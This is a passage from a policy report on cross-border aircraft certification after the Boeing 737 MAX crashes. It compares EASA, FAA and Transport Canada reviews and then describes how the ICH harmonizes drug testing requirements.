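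EASA inherited these gaps because it chose what to examine from what Boeing and the FAA described. Suppose that each authority overlooks one dangerous feature in ten. If they work independently, both will overlook about one in a hundred. But if the second examines only the features that the first recognized as important, it will also miss everything the first missed, so both will still overlook one in ten. The second review then improves how known problems are handled but does very little to reveal unknown ones.

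The panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper on it. It also thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the column. If applications to EASA had to list issue papers under Revision 5, as they do now, EASA would have known to examine MCAS.

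American and European regulations also share a harmonized rule for new versions of old aircraft, which requires the manufacturer to reassess the parts it has changed and the parts affected by the change. The angle-of-attack sensors on the MAX fell outside this reassessment because they were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. A second regulator applying the same rule had no particular reason to notice the gap. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule.

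During its original validation, EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures spread through the aircraft. Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document. Reviewing it could have helped EASA, but might not have exposed the danger, since Boeing had never extended the analysis to the low-speed version of MCAS.

### EASA's conditions for the aircraft's return

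On April 1, 2019, EASA told the FAA that it intended to approve the MAX modifications itself and conduct a broader review of the flight control system and everything connected to it, such as the autopilot, displays and alerts. EASA wanted the broader review to determine whether other changed parts of the aircraft had weaknesses like those of MCAS. Under the normal TIP procedure, EASA would have left most of this work to the FAA.

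EASA's test pilots flew the aircraft with and without MCAS. They confirmed that the MAX needed the function to comply fully with the rules on handling near a stall, but that it remained stable and could land safely without it. EASA also audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplies the flight control computer. Its pilots then tested several failures in Boeing's engineering simulator, and the results did not always match the expected results Boeing had recorded. None of these discrepancies amounted to an unsafe condition, but they show that regulators need to test some of a manufacturer's analysis as well as read it.

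EASA allowed the MAX back into service in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Its conditions were:

- new flight control software, which compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, permits only one MCAS activation each time the angle becomes too high, and limits how far the stabilizer can move;
- a working alert on every aircraft when the two sensors disagree, which had previously functioned only if the airline bought an optional gauge;
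- rerouted stabilizer wiring;
- revised flight manual procedures and a stricter list of the equipment that must work before departure;
- new pilot training, including practical exercises;
- a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a flight without passengers before each aircraft resumed service.

Boeing also agreed to improve the reliability of angle-of-attack data, first on the forthcoming 737-10 and later on existing aircraft. Within 12 months, it was to assess with the FAA and EASA how well pilots could use the cockpit alerts.

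EASA's review was largely but not completely independent. EASA worked alongside the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. It relied partly on the other authorities' tests for one failure of the trim system, because the pandemic had limited its access to the simulator. It planned to finish that work after the return to service. According to the FAA, all the foreign authorities reviewed identical data from Boeing. EASA could repeat tests and challenge assumptions, but it still depended on Boeing for much of its information, and Boeing's descriptions had been inadequate the first time.

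#### Where EASA and the FAA disagreed

The regulators disagreed most clearly about the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can keep it shaking for the entire flight. EASA's simulator tests had shown that the procedure for unreliable airspeed put too much work on the crew, and EASA's revised procedure lets pilots stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker.

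The FAA tested this idea and rejected it. Six of its pilots, between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall, tried it in 42 test cases over 15.5 hours of simulated flight. They eventually pulled the correct breaker, but they couldn't do so while keeping their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened and their attention on flying, and one had to leave his seat. The FAA also found that pulling one of the neighboring breakers by mistake would silence the stick shaker but create new hazards that the crew might not notice.

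Both positions are reasonable. EASA tested the strain of flying with a false warning, while the FAA tested the difficulty of turning it off. The FAA also rated the false warning a "major" failure, which reduces safety margins but leaves the crew able to do its work. It therefore considered silencing the stick shaker desirable but not necessary. A more severe rating would have required a way to silence it. Two authorities reviewing the same risk independently can thus judge it differently without either having overlooked anything.

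EASA added two restrictions to its own version of the flight manual. One raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, because Boeing had not justified its assumption that pilots would recognize a failure within half a second, and EASA allowed them a full second instead. The other prohibited certain high-precision approaches that require special authorization. Boeing had not suitably tested how a sensor failure would affect navigation accuracy during these approaches, so EASA ran its own simulator tests, and the results did not fully meet its objective.

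EASA's original validation had also included the half-second assumption, so the restriction corrected an earlier European judgment as well as an American one.

### Which problems did EASA find first?

The FAA's summary makes it harder to tell who found the additional defects, although EASA's report could give the impression that its own review found most of them.

A fault in one bundle of the 737 MAX's stabilizer wiring could have caused a runaway stabilizer without any involvement from MCAS. EASA says it identified this risk during its review of failures that could affect several functions at once. In one part of its summary, the FAA attributes the discovery to its own re-examination of the stabilizer controls, while in another it says it evaluated a finding of noncompliance by Boeing. None of these accounts gives a date for the discovery, so they do not show who identified the risk first.

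The origin of the autopilot changes is also unclear. The MAX's autopilot did not disconnect automatically when the stick shaker activated. EASA attributes the correction to observations during simulator tests, whereas the FAA says that Boeing chose to include it and that it was unrelated to the accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already questioned the autopilot's behavior in October 2019, more than a year before the EASA and FAA documents appeared. Boeing and the FAA identified a third defect through a safety analysis, a very unlikely fault in the flight control computer that required a quick response from the pilots. EASA does not claim to have discovered this fault.

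EASA's influence is easier to see in the review's methods than in its discoveries. American guidance did not cover the force pilots need to turn the stabilizer by hand, so Boeing had to show compliance by a method from an EASA Certification Review Item. EASA also proposed its wide review of the flight controls three weeks after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA says its initial efforts focused on when MCAS activates and resets, and that it took a broader approach later. EASA therefore probably pushed for a wide review first, although the FAA does not attribute its change of approach to EASA.

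### Canada's charge of overreliance

The House of Commons transport committee in Ottawa held hearings on Transport Canada's role in the 737 MAX case between February 2020 and February 2021. Niles reported in *Canadian Regulators Urged To Be ‘Skeptical’ Of FAA Findings* that many witnesses called the department "overly reliant" on the FAA and other foreign authorities and raised concerns about rubber stamping. The New Democratic Party made the same criticism, pointing out that on November 19, 2018, three weeks after the Lion Air crash, Transport Canada and the FAA had signed a plan whose goals included "reduced or no further technical review" of each other's approvals.

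Transport Canada defended its validation of the 737 MAX by arguing that the information it received was incomplete. In testimony recorded in the House of Commons transport committee's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Accidents*, David Turnbull, the department's director of national aircraft certification, said that his staff had asked about MCAS in 2016 and that the decision to validate the aircraft was correct given the information they received. He added that poor communication between Boeing and the FAA about what MCAS did had affected the Canadian review.

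This fits what the international panel found. Canada had looked at MCAS, which suggests that it did not simply copy the FAA. But when it asked about the system, it accepted an inadequate explanation, so it still relied heavily on whoever gave that explanation.

The defense is less convincing on two other concerns that Canadian officials raised after their test flights in 2016. One was how to interpret the rule on stall identification, the signs a pilot uses to recognize a stall. The other, according to the New Democratic Party, arose after the nose pitched up unexpectedly during a rapid descent. Officials wondered whether the nose might also pitch down during a climb, were dissatisfied with Boeing's explanation, and warned that the behavior could surprise a busy crew.

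Transport Canada approved the MAX on June 23, 2017, with both questions still open. According to the concern papers, it did so because Boeing had asked for approval that month so that it could meet its delivery commitments to Canadian airlines. The department would discuss the FAA's position later, when it validated the 737-9. Turnbull told the House of Commons transport committee that it was not uncommon to consider delivery dates when setting priorities, but that the department was "not necessarily constrained" by them.

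The party's account does not establish that Canada found the MCAS defect and ignored it, since it does not identify MCAS as the cause of the pitch-up. The stall question came closer to the defect, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the FAA re-examine whether MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall identification system. The FAA then ran tests and confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behavior complied with the rules with and without MCAS.

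Transport Canada was more demanding after the grounding. It refused to lift its airspace restriction until it was satisfied with the pilots' workload, the design of the flight controls and the minimum training, according to committee testimony on openparliament.ca. Turnbull also said that the department had pushed strongly for simulator training and that Boeing accepted this in early 2020. The FAA's training board had provisionally decided in 2019 that ground training would be enough. Canadian pressure seems to have contributed to the stricter requirement, but it was probably not the only reason, because Boeing changed the software again after the board's decision.

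The House of Commons transport committee published its report on June 9, 2021. According to CFJC Today's *Report says Canada needs to bolster plane certification* (2021), the report called for a more skeptical approach to FAA approvals, despite officials' assurances that validation was rigorous. The 14 proposals in the committee's *List of Recommendations* include additional technical assessment of FAA-certified aircraft and a review of Canada's agreements on harmonizing certification. The committee also wanted closer formal collaboration with foreign authorities, including a permanent exchange of representatives.

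### Would better disclosure have been enough?

If the main failure was that Boeing and the FAA did not explain MCAS, better disclosure and joint review might have prevented the accidents with much less work than a second full examination. The panel's findings considerably support this view. Its members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Turnbull's testimony and EASA's complaint about highlighting also imply that their specialists would have acted differently with better information. These judgments were made in hindsight, and EASA and Transport Canada had an interest in blaming the information they received. Still, experienced engineers tend to question the use of a single sensor to move such a powerful control surface once they see it.

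However, Transport Canada, the FAA and EASA were already evaluating pilot training jointly in 2016 and 2017, according to the House of Commons transport committee. In early 2016 the description of MCAS had disappeared from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA's training board did not understand the system well enough to judge what pilots needed to know. Its foreign partners presumably didn't either.

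Manufacturers may also fail to disclose a change because they don't recognize its importance. A duty to report novel features would have helped little if Boeing's engineers honestly believed that MCAS was not novel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that manufacturers describe every functional change early, whatever its preliminary hazard rating, and list all proposed changes, "no matter how trivial", with their connections to other systems. This would have brought MCAS to the regulators' attention even if no one had realized it was dangerous. It would work less well against a company that deliberately withheld information, as the Canadian committee says Boeing did.

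A regulator with a full description of MCAS could still have decided that the crew would cope with a failure, because some of the mistaken assumptions came from official guidance that it might have accepted. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS failure within four seconds, a figure it took from FAA guidance that tells test pilots how long to wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. The panel found no studies to support the figure, and research on airline pilots showed considerably longer reaction times.

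The case for independent review is strongest in flight and simulator testing, where a foreign authority can use its own pilots to observe how the aircraft behaves. Canada's test flights and EASA's later simulator sessions both produced observations that did not match what Boeing had told the regulators to expect. But EASA's success after 2019 is a poor guide to what ordinary independent review could achieve. By then its engineers knew which system had failed and how, they had about 20 months, and commercial pressure to approve the aircraft could not easily override their concerns. The FAA alone spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the modified MAX, an effort no authority could repeat for every foreign design.

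The evidence best supports combining full disclosure of changes with some tests that the validating authority chooses independently of what the first authority considers important. Either would have given EASA a better chance of finding the problem before 2017. For Canada, the more urgent reform may have been another of the committee's recommendations, that Transport Canada should not validate an aircraft until it has fully addressed all significant concerns. Its test pilots had already done independent work in 2016, but the department approved the aircraft before resolving their questions.

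## How European review of US aircraft has changed since the MAX returned

In January 2021, with the MAX about to return to European service, EASA's then executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. EASA would review American designs more independently, so that it could make its own safety assessments, and would pay more attention to human factors. The same would apply to aircraft from Canada and Brazil.

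Ky's statement did not change the agreement with the FAA, and Revision 7 of the TIP, issued almost three years later, still requires EASA to rely on the FAA as far as possible. EASA can widen its review by adding subjects to its Safety Emphasis Item list, which entitles it to participate in the technical work of a validation. Both agencies log what they add and remove. These logs are better evidence of a change than a speech, but they show only what each agency may examine, not how thoroughly it does so.

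### What the agencies added to their lists

EASA's list dates from March 2018, and at first the agency mostly shortened it. It removed three items that July. In September 2019, six months after grounding the MAX, it was still deleting items that duplicated other criteria and narrowing the wording of the rest. Apart from an item on air medical services, EASA made its first additions in September 2021, eight months after Ky's statement. They covered stability augmentation systems, fuselage doors and latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until something else fails or an inspection finds them.

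The stability item applies to every stability augmentation, automatic or power-operated system that an aircraft needs to meet the rules on flight characteristics. EASA may ask the manufacturer to record and agree which functions those are. MCAS is one such function, because the MAX needed it to comply fully with the rules on handling near a stall. Had such an item been in force, EASA could have asked for the list of functions even if nobody had called MCAS novel. Boeing would still have had to put MCAS on the list, but engineers are less likely to misjudge whether an aircraft needs a function to comply than whether the function is new, because the first question is more factual.

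EASA gave no reason for the item in its log, so the resemblance to MCAS does not prove a connection. The list also does not cover everything that went wrong on the MAX. It includes an item on how aircraft systems manage erroneous air data, such as false airspeed readings, but only for new types and newly installed avionics suites, so the item would not apply to a new version of an old airliner that keeps its existing avionics.

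In December 2025 EASA added items on system safety requirements and on how to classify the danger of running off a runway. The first could be a lesson from the MAX, since Boeing had not updated its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. But EASA may also have been responding to the FAA's recently adopted rule on system safety assessments, because one of the accepted grounds for listing a subject is a new standard that one side has little experience applying.

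The FAA has also both added and removed items on its own list, which covers European airliners. In April 2022 it added items on human factors and on dissimilarity, the use of different hardware or software in critical systems so that one design error cannot disable all of them. When the FAA (2023) reorganized the list that October, it deleted six items, added five that trigger a technical validation, and moved seven, including touch screens, to Part 2, where items do not trigger one. Replacing cockpit knobs with a touch screen on a European airliner therefore no longer triggers an FAA technical validation on its own, though the same change by an American company still triggers one by EASA.

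In May 2025 the FAA removed four items on flight controls and related systems from its list, citing the new system safety rule, and added one on safety assessments. The removed items can still apply to a project whose certification basis predates the rule. This is roughly how the lists are supposed to work, with an agency watching a subject closely while the standards are unsettled and removing it from the list when they improve.

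The logs therefore only partly support Ky's statement. EASA gave itself more scope to examine flight controls and safety analysis, but the FAA added comparable subjects for European aircraft, which a loss of confidence in American certification does not easily explain.

### The 737-7 and 737-10

Boeing's newest MAX models have been the first large test of the changed relationship. The FAA certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX, on August 3, 2026, as Reuters reported in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026). It certified the largest, the 737-10, on October 20, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). Boeing had originally planned for the 737-10 to enter service in 2020, nearly six years earlier, as Corry (2026) noted in *Boeing secures certification for Max 10, what happens next?*

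As of early December 2026, EASA does not appear to have approved the 737 MAX 7 or MAX 10, which is slower than officials expected. In June, FAA Deputy Administrator Chris Rocheleau predicted that EASA would validate both aircraft at the same time as the FAA or very soon afterward. Florian Guillermet, who became EASA's director in 2024, called the MAX 10 a top priority and said that few hurdles remained, according to Shepardson's *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes*. But on the day the FAA certified the MAX 10, Boeing was still aiming for European and Canadian approval in "months", according to Ostrower's *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”*.

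Such a gap is weak evidence of distrust. Some of the delay may be administrative, because EASA has to wait for the FAA's final compliance statement. A delay is not inevitable, though, since both agencies approved the 737-8 in the same month in 2017. The 737-7 may also be a lower priority in Europe, since Guillermet singled out the larger model.

Most of the known causes of the six-year delay lie in the United States. Boeing discovered that the engine anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions unless the pilots intervened, and it had to develop and certify a fix. The paperwork was also demanding. In July 2026, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) put flight testing of the 737-10 at 98 percent complete, after 972 flights totaling about 2,060 hours. But Boeing was still submitting safety assessments and had completed only 60 percent of the fourth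 round of its development assurance reviews, which check that engineers followed a disciplined process in developing complex systems. Ryan reported that the 737-10 was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of Congress's December 2020 law, which cover safety assessments as well as human factors.

EASA's review probably overlapped with the FAA's. Rocheleau said in June that the FAA was making sure there was "a comfort level between our two authorities" before the aircraft flew. This suggests the FAA wanted to settle European concerns, or at least to know what they were, before it issued its own certificate. If so, EASA's questions could have delayed the FAA's approval as well as its own, and the time between the two approvals would understate their effect.

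#### A disagreement that the new design resolves

The clearest European influence on the 737-10 is its enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Boeing had agreed to develop when EASA let the MAX back into service. Boeing designed it to prevent erroneous warnings and make the cockpit effects of a faulty sensor less confusing. The 737-7 will have it too, and Boeing will retrofit it to MAX aircraft already in service.

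The FAA's certification of the 737-10 has set deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Newly certificated 737s must have the angle-of-attack and crew-alerting protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. According to Ryan, the required changes include a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

That last requirement bears on the agencies' disagreement over pulling a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker. A proper way for pilots to silence the warning would address EASA's concern about workload without creating the hazards the FAA found. The two agencies applied different procedures to the same aircraft for almost six years, and Boeing's redesign should make both unnecessary. Aviation benefited because EASA did not simply defer to the FAA, although the result took most of a decade after the crashes.

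The agencies may still disagree over new issues. Shortly before it certified the 737-10, the FAA examined a software problem affecting automated navigation during some missed approaches, when a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. It concluded that the problem did not threaten safety. EASA can accept that judgment or, if the subject falls within its work plan, ask for the reasoning.

### The 777X and its flight controls

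The 777X, the new generation of Boeing's largest twin-engine airliner, is further from approval. In July 2026 Boeing said that the first version, the 777-9, had flown more than 4,800 hours but was only halfway through its planned certification testing. Boeing was aiming for a first delivery in 2027. Guillot (2026) wrote in *L'EDITO. Le calendrier du 777X se tend encore davantage pour Boeing* that by September the schedule was tightening further, to the dismay of the first customers. With so much testing left, neither the FAA nor EASA is close to a final decision.

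In *EASA Executive Director Guillermet Stresses Strong Ties With FAA*, Massy-Beresford and Flottau described the Boeing certification campaigns that Guillermet inherited at EASA, including the 777X's, as complicated and "sometimes contentious".

The flight controls are an obvious place for disagreement because the 777X is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers and electrical signals carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. EASA's list sets out several questions that it can ask about any such design:

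- Could one underlying fault disable several supposedly independent parts of the flight controls? EASA has written guidance on these common-mode failures and says the FAA has no similar paper.
- Could a corrupted signal move a control surface? Both agencies have papers on this, but EASA does not consider the two equivalent.
- Could the crew still land safely if a control jammed in the last moments before touchdown? The FAA uses a different method for this phase of flight.
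- Has the manufacturer tested the control software in all the situations that pilots could foreseeably encounter? EASA considers the usual handling tests for conventional aircraft insufficient, and may require a more formal record of what the manufacturer tested.

The list shows which questions EASA can put to Boeing, but not which of them have caused trouble on the 777X. It also shows that closer scrutiny of flight controls need not come from suspicion of the FAA. The FAA has its own broad item on electronic flight controls in European aircraft. In that item, it acknowledges that current regulations and guidance do not adequately ensure the intended level of safety.

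Some differences between EASA and FAA requirements could lead to more testing. Boeing still needs approval to begin demonstrations for extended operations, in which a twin-engine airliner flies far from the nearest airport where it could land. When a manufacturer wants approval for these flights without first building up experience in service, EASA requires a propulsion test that the FAA does not. The test must include a representative pylon, the structure that joins the engine to the wing, because EASA reasons that a test without one could miss interactions between the engine and its mounting.

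### Less review for small aircraft

While the large airliners were under review, EASA and the FAA agreed to examine each other's small aircraft much less. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, put a simplified validation process into effect on October 28, 2024. The current version dates from February 25, 2026.

The procedure covers gliders, balloons, small helicopters with one main rotor, and small airplanes within limits on speed and altitude. They must have a "conventional architecture", meaning they resemble products both agencies have already approved, with accepted ways of showing compliance. The procedure normally excludes aircraft with electric or hybrid propulsion. For the small airplanes and helicopters that qualify, the agreement is an exception to the rule that a new design always gets a technical validation.

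The certificating authority checks the design against both authorities' requirements. The validating authority reads the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, the noise and emissions data, and anything on its list of Safety Emphasis Items, and has two months to comment. It also deals with any new special condition, exemption, equivalent safety finding or method of compliance. It leaves all other findings to the certificating authority, and issues its certificate once that authority has confirmed compliance and dealt with the comments.

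The agencies want to stop routinely reviewing the manuals after two years of experience, if the certificating authority has fixed the problems the reviews reveal. They eventually want to accept low-risk products automatically, which would require changes to the safety agreement and the TIP. To prepare, they are recording the comments each makes on the other's manuals, training EASA staff in the FAA's requirements, and planning yearly workshops. They have also promised to shorten their Safety Emphasis Item lists for small aircraft or move items to Part 2.

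This is a sensible order in which to extend trust. The validating authority first checks a sample of the work that is easy to review, records what it finds, and stops checking only if the errors stop. The weak point is again the classification, because the certificating authority largely decides whether a design is conventional and consults its counterpart when in doubt. Boeing's engineers had no such doubt about MCAS. But an error in a two-seat airplane endangers far fewer people than one in an airliner, so the agencies can learn from it at less risk.

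Daeschler's letter presents the change as a way to free scarce staff for innovative and higher-risk projects. On that reasoning, less review of small aircraft is compatible with the closer review of airliners that Ky promised, and may even free some of the staff it needs.

### Has trust recovered?

Relations between the US and European regulators soured after the crashes, but Shepardson reported that officials on both sides, Rocheleau and Guillermet, described a much better relationship at a safety conference in Chantilly, Virginia, in June 2026. Rocheleau added that the agencies were working on a data-sharing agreement to improve certification and risk management. The FAA (2026) published a list of joint pledges from the conference, including more exchange of information about safety oversight, closer coordination on new risks such as satellite navigation interference, and regular meetings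 between the agencies' leaders to review progress.

The pledges contain no targets or deadlines, and some of them conflict. The agencies want to speed up the approval of advanced technologies and the introduction of automated cockpit systems, but they also say they are saving their reviewers' time for this kind of project. The data-sharing agreement could be more valuable, since EASA missed the danger of MCAS largely because it was not given relevant information. To help EASA catch similar dangers, the agreement would have to give it access to ordinary design changes, including those the FAA considers unimportant, because sharing only finished reports would help much less.

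The simplified procedure is better evidence than the speeches because each agency gave up a right to review that it had previously used, but it provides little evidence about airliners. The most informative evidence on airliners would be the agencies' own figures on EASA's validation work, but the FAA's statement on the conference includes none. A fall in EASA's validation hours since 2021 would suggest renewed trust only if EASA had kept finding and resolving real problems.

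### What closer review has cost

Delays to the new MAX models have been expensive, but very little of the expense can be traced to EASA. *EIGHT years later* (Corry, 2026) reports that about 30 finished 737-7s were waiting for delivery when the FAA approved the model, and that Southwest Airlines had 256 on firm order. Southwest, an American airline, needed only the FAA's certificate. The 737-10 has 1,555 orders from more than 30 customers, some of them European, but none of them could have taken delivery before October 2026, even if EASA had approved the aircraft without reviewing it.

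So far, the measurable effect on European airlines has been the wait since the FAA's approval. Ryanair, the Irish airline, expects its first 737-10 as early as the first quarter of 2027, according to ch-aviation's *Ryanair now expects first B737 MAX 10 in early 1Q27* (2026). WestJet, a Canadian airline, is due to receive the first 737-10 delivered to any airline, also in 2027, as Werner (2026) reported in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*. If both dates hold, EASA's separate decision will have delayed Ryanair's first delivery by a few months at most.

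Manufacturers also pay for extra tests, engineers' time and EASA's fees, and they have to plan around decisions they cannot predict. Mike Sinnett, who runs Boeing's development programs, said that "certainty is more important than flow" and that two years earlier the path to certification had not been clear enough. He was talking about regulation in general, not Europe in particular, but his remark suggests that EASA could reduce the burden without reviewing less if it told companies early which subjects it will examine and kept to that list unless it found a problem.

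Boeing and its customers will also pay to retrofit the angle-of-attack system to the MAX fleet by 2029. EASA is partly responsible for that cost, but the retrofit makes the cockpit safer, so its cost should be counted separately from the cost of repeating a test that the FAA has already done well.

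## Common test requirements for new drugs: the work of the ICH

Medicines regulators have gone further than the FAA and EASA in agreeing on what a company must show. An aircraft manufacturer that wants approval from both agencies still has to satisfy two separate sets of rules. Medicines regulators have reached most of their agreement through the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), where they and drug companies write joint guidelines on testing, making and monitoring medicines. A company that follows the guidelines can submit largely the same evidence in many countries, although two regulators can still reach opposite decisions.

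### From three regions to 25 members

Before 1990, Europe, Japan and the United States each applied their own testing rules. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), experts had long recognized the differences in reproductive toxicity testing, which uses animals to look for harm to fertility and offspring. The most urgent problem was stability testing, which shows how long a drug keeps. Companies had to run several sets of storage studies on the same product to satisfy regulators in all three markets.

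Plans for a joint body took shape at a WHO conference in Paris in 1989, and the ICH began work in April 1990. Its six founders were the European Commission, the FDA, Japan's health ministry, and the trade associations of research-based drug companies in the same three regions. Companies could offer practical knowledge because they ran the tests and knew where the rules conflicted. They also gained a part in writing requirements they would have to meet.

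The ICH was originally called the International Conference on Harmonisation, and its founders dominated it for 25 years. In 2012 its steering committee agreed to give regulators the final say over guidelines. On October 23, 2015, the ICH became a nonprofit association under Swiss law and made an Assembly of all its members its main decision-making body. In its announcement, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015), the ICH promised a "truly global initiative" in which regulators from other countries would join the founders.

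The ICH grew from 8 members in 2015 to 18 by mid-2021. The 18 included the regulators of Brazil, Canada, China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and Turkey. The British regulator, which had taken part through the EU, became an observer after Brexit and then a full member, according to the ECA Academy's *MHRA (UK) now also a full ICH Member*. Egypt was the first African member, as Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP* reported. Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025) from Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator. By June 2026 the ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

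The ICH had produced 67 guidelines by 2021. It labels them Q for manufacturing quality, S for safety studies in animals and laboratories, E for trials in people, and M for subjects that span these categories.

### How E6(R3) became a national rule

E6 is the ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, the rules for protecting people in trials and producing data that regulators can trust. The first version dates from 1996. Under the third revision, E6(R3), companies should focus on what matters most for the participants' safety and the reliability of the results. In a trial of a blood-pressure tablet, for example, the blood-pressure readings deserve more checking than the exact time a nurse weighed a patient.

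Any member or observer can propose a topic for a guideline. The management committee, a smaller group of regulators and industry associations, recommends proposals to the Assembly, which seeks agreement among all members. If they can't agree, only the regulators vote, but up to 2021 the Assembly had approved every topic by consensus. A small working group then writes a concept paper, which describes the problem and the issues to settle, and a business plan on costs and benefits. The management committee approves both. It approved the concept paper for E6(R3) in November 2019, and the guideline then went through the ICH's five steps.

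At Step 1, experts from regulators and industry write a draft, and the leaders of each delegation sign it when they agree. Universities run many trials too, so six academic experts worked with the E6(R3) group. The group published its draft principles in April 2021, well before the usual consultation, and more than 5,500 people attended two webinars on them.

In Step 2, all members, including the industry associations, should first reach consensus on the technical text. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft for public consultation. E6(R3) reached this point in May 2023, although the group had hoped to consult the public in 2022.

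At Step 3, each regulator collects comments in its own country or region and the working group revises the text. A regulator can extend its own consultation. In March 2025, for instance, the FDA reopened comments on Annex 2, a supplement to the guideline, according to FDA's *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025). Annex 2 covers trials that take place partly outside clinics or use data from routine medical care.

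Only regulators adopt the final guideline at Step 4. They approved the principles and Annex 1, which covers ordinary trials, on January 6, 2025, after a process of more than five years (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Annex 2 followed on June 3, 2026.

Step 5 takes place in each country. No ICH body votes, because each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law. The dates for the principles and Annex 1 are:

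- **European Union:** July 23, 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Annex 2 follows on January 15, 2027.
- **United States:** FDA (2025) published the final guidance on September 9, 2025.
- **China:** The guideline applies to all drug trials that start after March 31, 2026, according to Freyr's *China Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*. A revised Chinese regulation based on it took effect on September 1, 2026, as Global Law Office (2026) reported.
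- **Canada:** Health Canada (2025) set April 1, 2026, as the effective date.
- **Japan:** The health ministry postponed its revised ordinance to around the summer of 2026, according to Pharma Japan's *MHLW Pushes Back GCP Ordinance Revision to Summer* (2026). The revision was still forthcoming on June 11, when an official discussed it at a briefing covered in Pharma Japan's *MHLW Official Urges Proper IRB Selection under New GCP Rules* (2026).

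A company running one trial in all five places therefore had to track at least four starting dates over more than a year.

### One guideline, several versions

The legal force of E6(R3) also varies. In the United States it is a nonbinding recommendation (Bieze 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*). In China, the regulator can reject data from a trial that broke the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move* describes this as the greatest risk for companies, since they could lose the product's market exclusivity as well as the money spent on the trial.

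China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), adapted the guideline rather than simply translating it. NMPA's *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the agency wrote the core principles into a regulation of 54 articles and added detail where Chinese law required it. The regulation omits operational advice, for which companies follow the ICH text. It lists tasks that a trial's principal investigator should not normally delegate. For Annex 2, companies will also have to deal with Chinese rules on data and human genetic material, according to Cisema, a consultancy.

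In its version, Health Canada expects each trial protocol to identify the factors critical to quality, the risks to them, and how the company will reduce those risks.

Japan helped found the ICH but still has local requirements after 30 years of harmonization. Its medicines agency, the PMDA, is using E6(R3) as an occasion to remove them. The agency wants a single ethics committee to review each trial, and it wants committees to accept most meeting documents in English. It also acknowledges that trial staff in Japan may be doing work that other regions do not require.

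The ICH has tried to measure such differences. It hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research organization, to survey regulators and about 30 companies in each of two rounds, with results in 2019 and 2021. The survey separately covered whether a regulator had formally implemented a guideline, changed its text, and followed it in practice. Regulators and companies generally agreed, and the results improved over time.

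The survey is useful because a regulator's own declaration is weak evidence of what its reviewers do. But companies can notice an extra demand more easily than a missing safeguard. The survey's definitions also favor lighter requirements, since they treat a change to a guideline as justified if it does not increase the regulatory burden. A regulator that added a test could therefore score worse than one that dropped a test.

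### The Common Technical Document

In 2000 the ICH agreed on a standard format for the file a company submits when it asks for approval. Guideline M4, the Common Technical Document, divides the file into five modules:

1. administrative information for the particular country or region;
2. overviews and summaries of the evidence;
3. the drug's chemistry, manufacture and quality controls;
4. reports of animal and laboratory studies;
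5. reports of clinical trials.

Modules 2 to 5 have the same structure everywhere. If the blood-pressure tablet from the earlier example damaged the livers of laboratory animals, reviewers in Tokyo and Ottawa would both find the study in Module 4. Reports of liver trouble in patients would be in Module 5. Before the common format, the company would have rearranged and partly rewritten the same results for each authority.

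An electronic version followed in 2003, and several countries now require it. The common format saves work on the application but does not by itself eliminate any experiments, because a regulator can still demand a study that others do not require. It makes such differences easier to see, and two regulators discussing a file can refer to the same sections.

### When foreign trials need a local study

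Even a perfectly conducted trial may not predict how a drug will work in another country. Guideline E5, adopted in 1998, addresses this problem. It distinguishes intrinsic factors, such as genes, body weight and liver condition, from extrinsic ones, such as diet, climate and medical practice. Under the guideline, regulators should accept foreign trials unless these factors are likely to change the drug's effect or the right dose. If there is doubt, the company may need to run a bridging study, a limited local trial that shows whether the foreign results apply.

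Suppose a company has tested a blood-pressure tablet on 4,000 European patients, mostly at 40 milligrams a day, and applies for approval in Japan. The Japanese reviewers first check whether the European trials meet Japan's standards for how trials are run, what the drug is compared with and how success is measured. If the trials don't meet those standards, a bridging study cannot make up for it.

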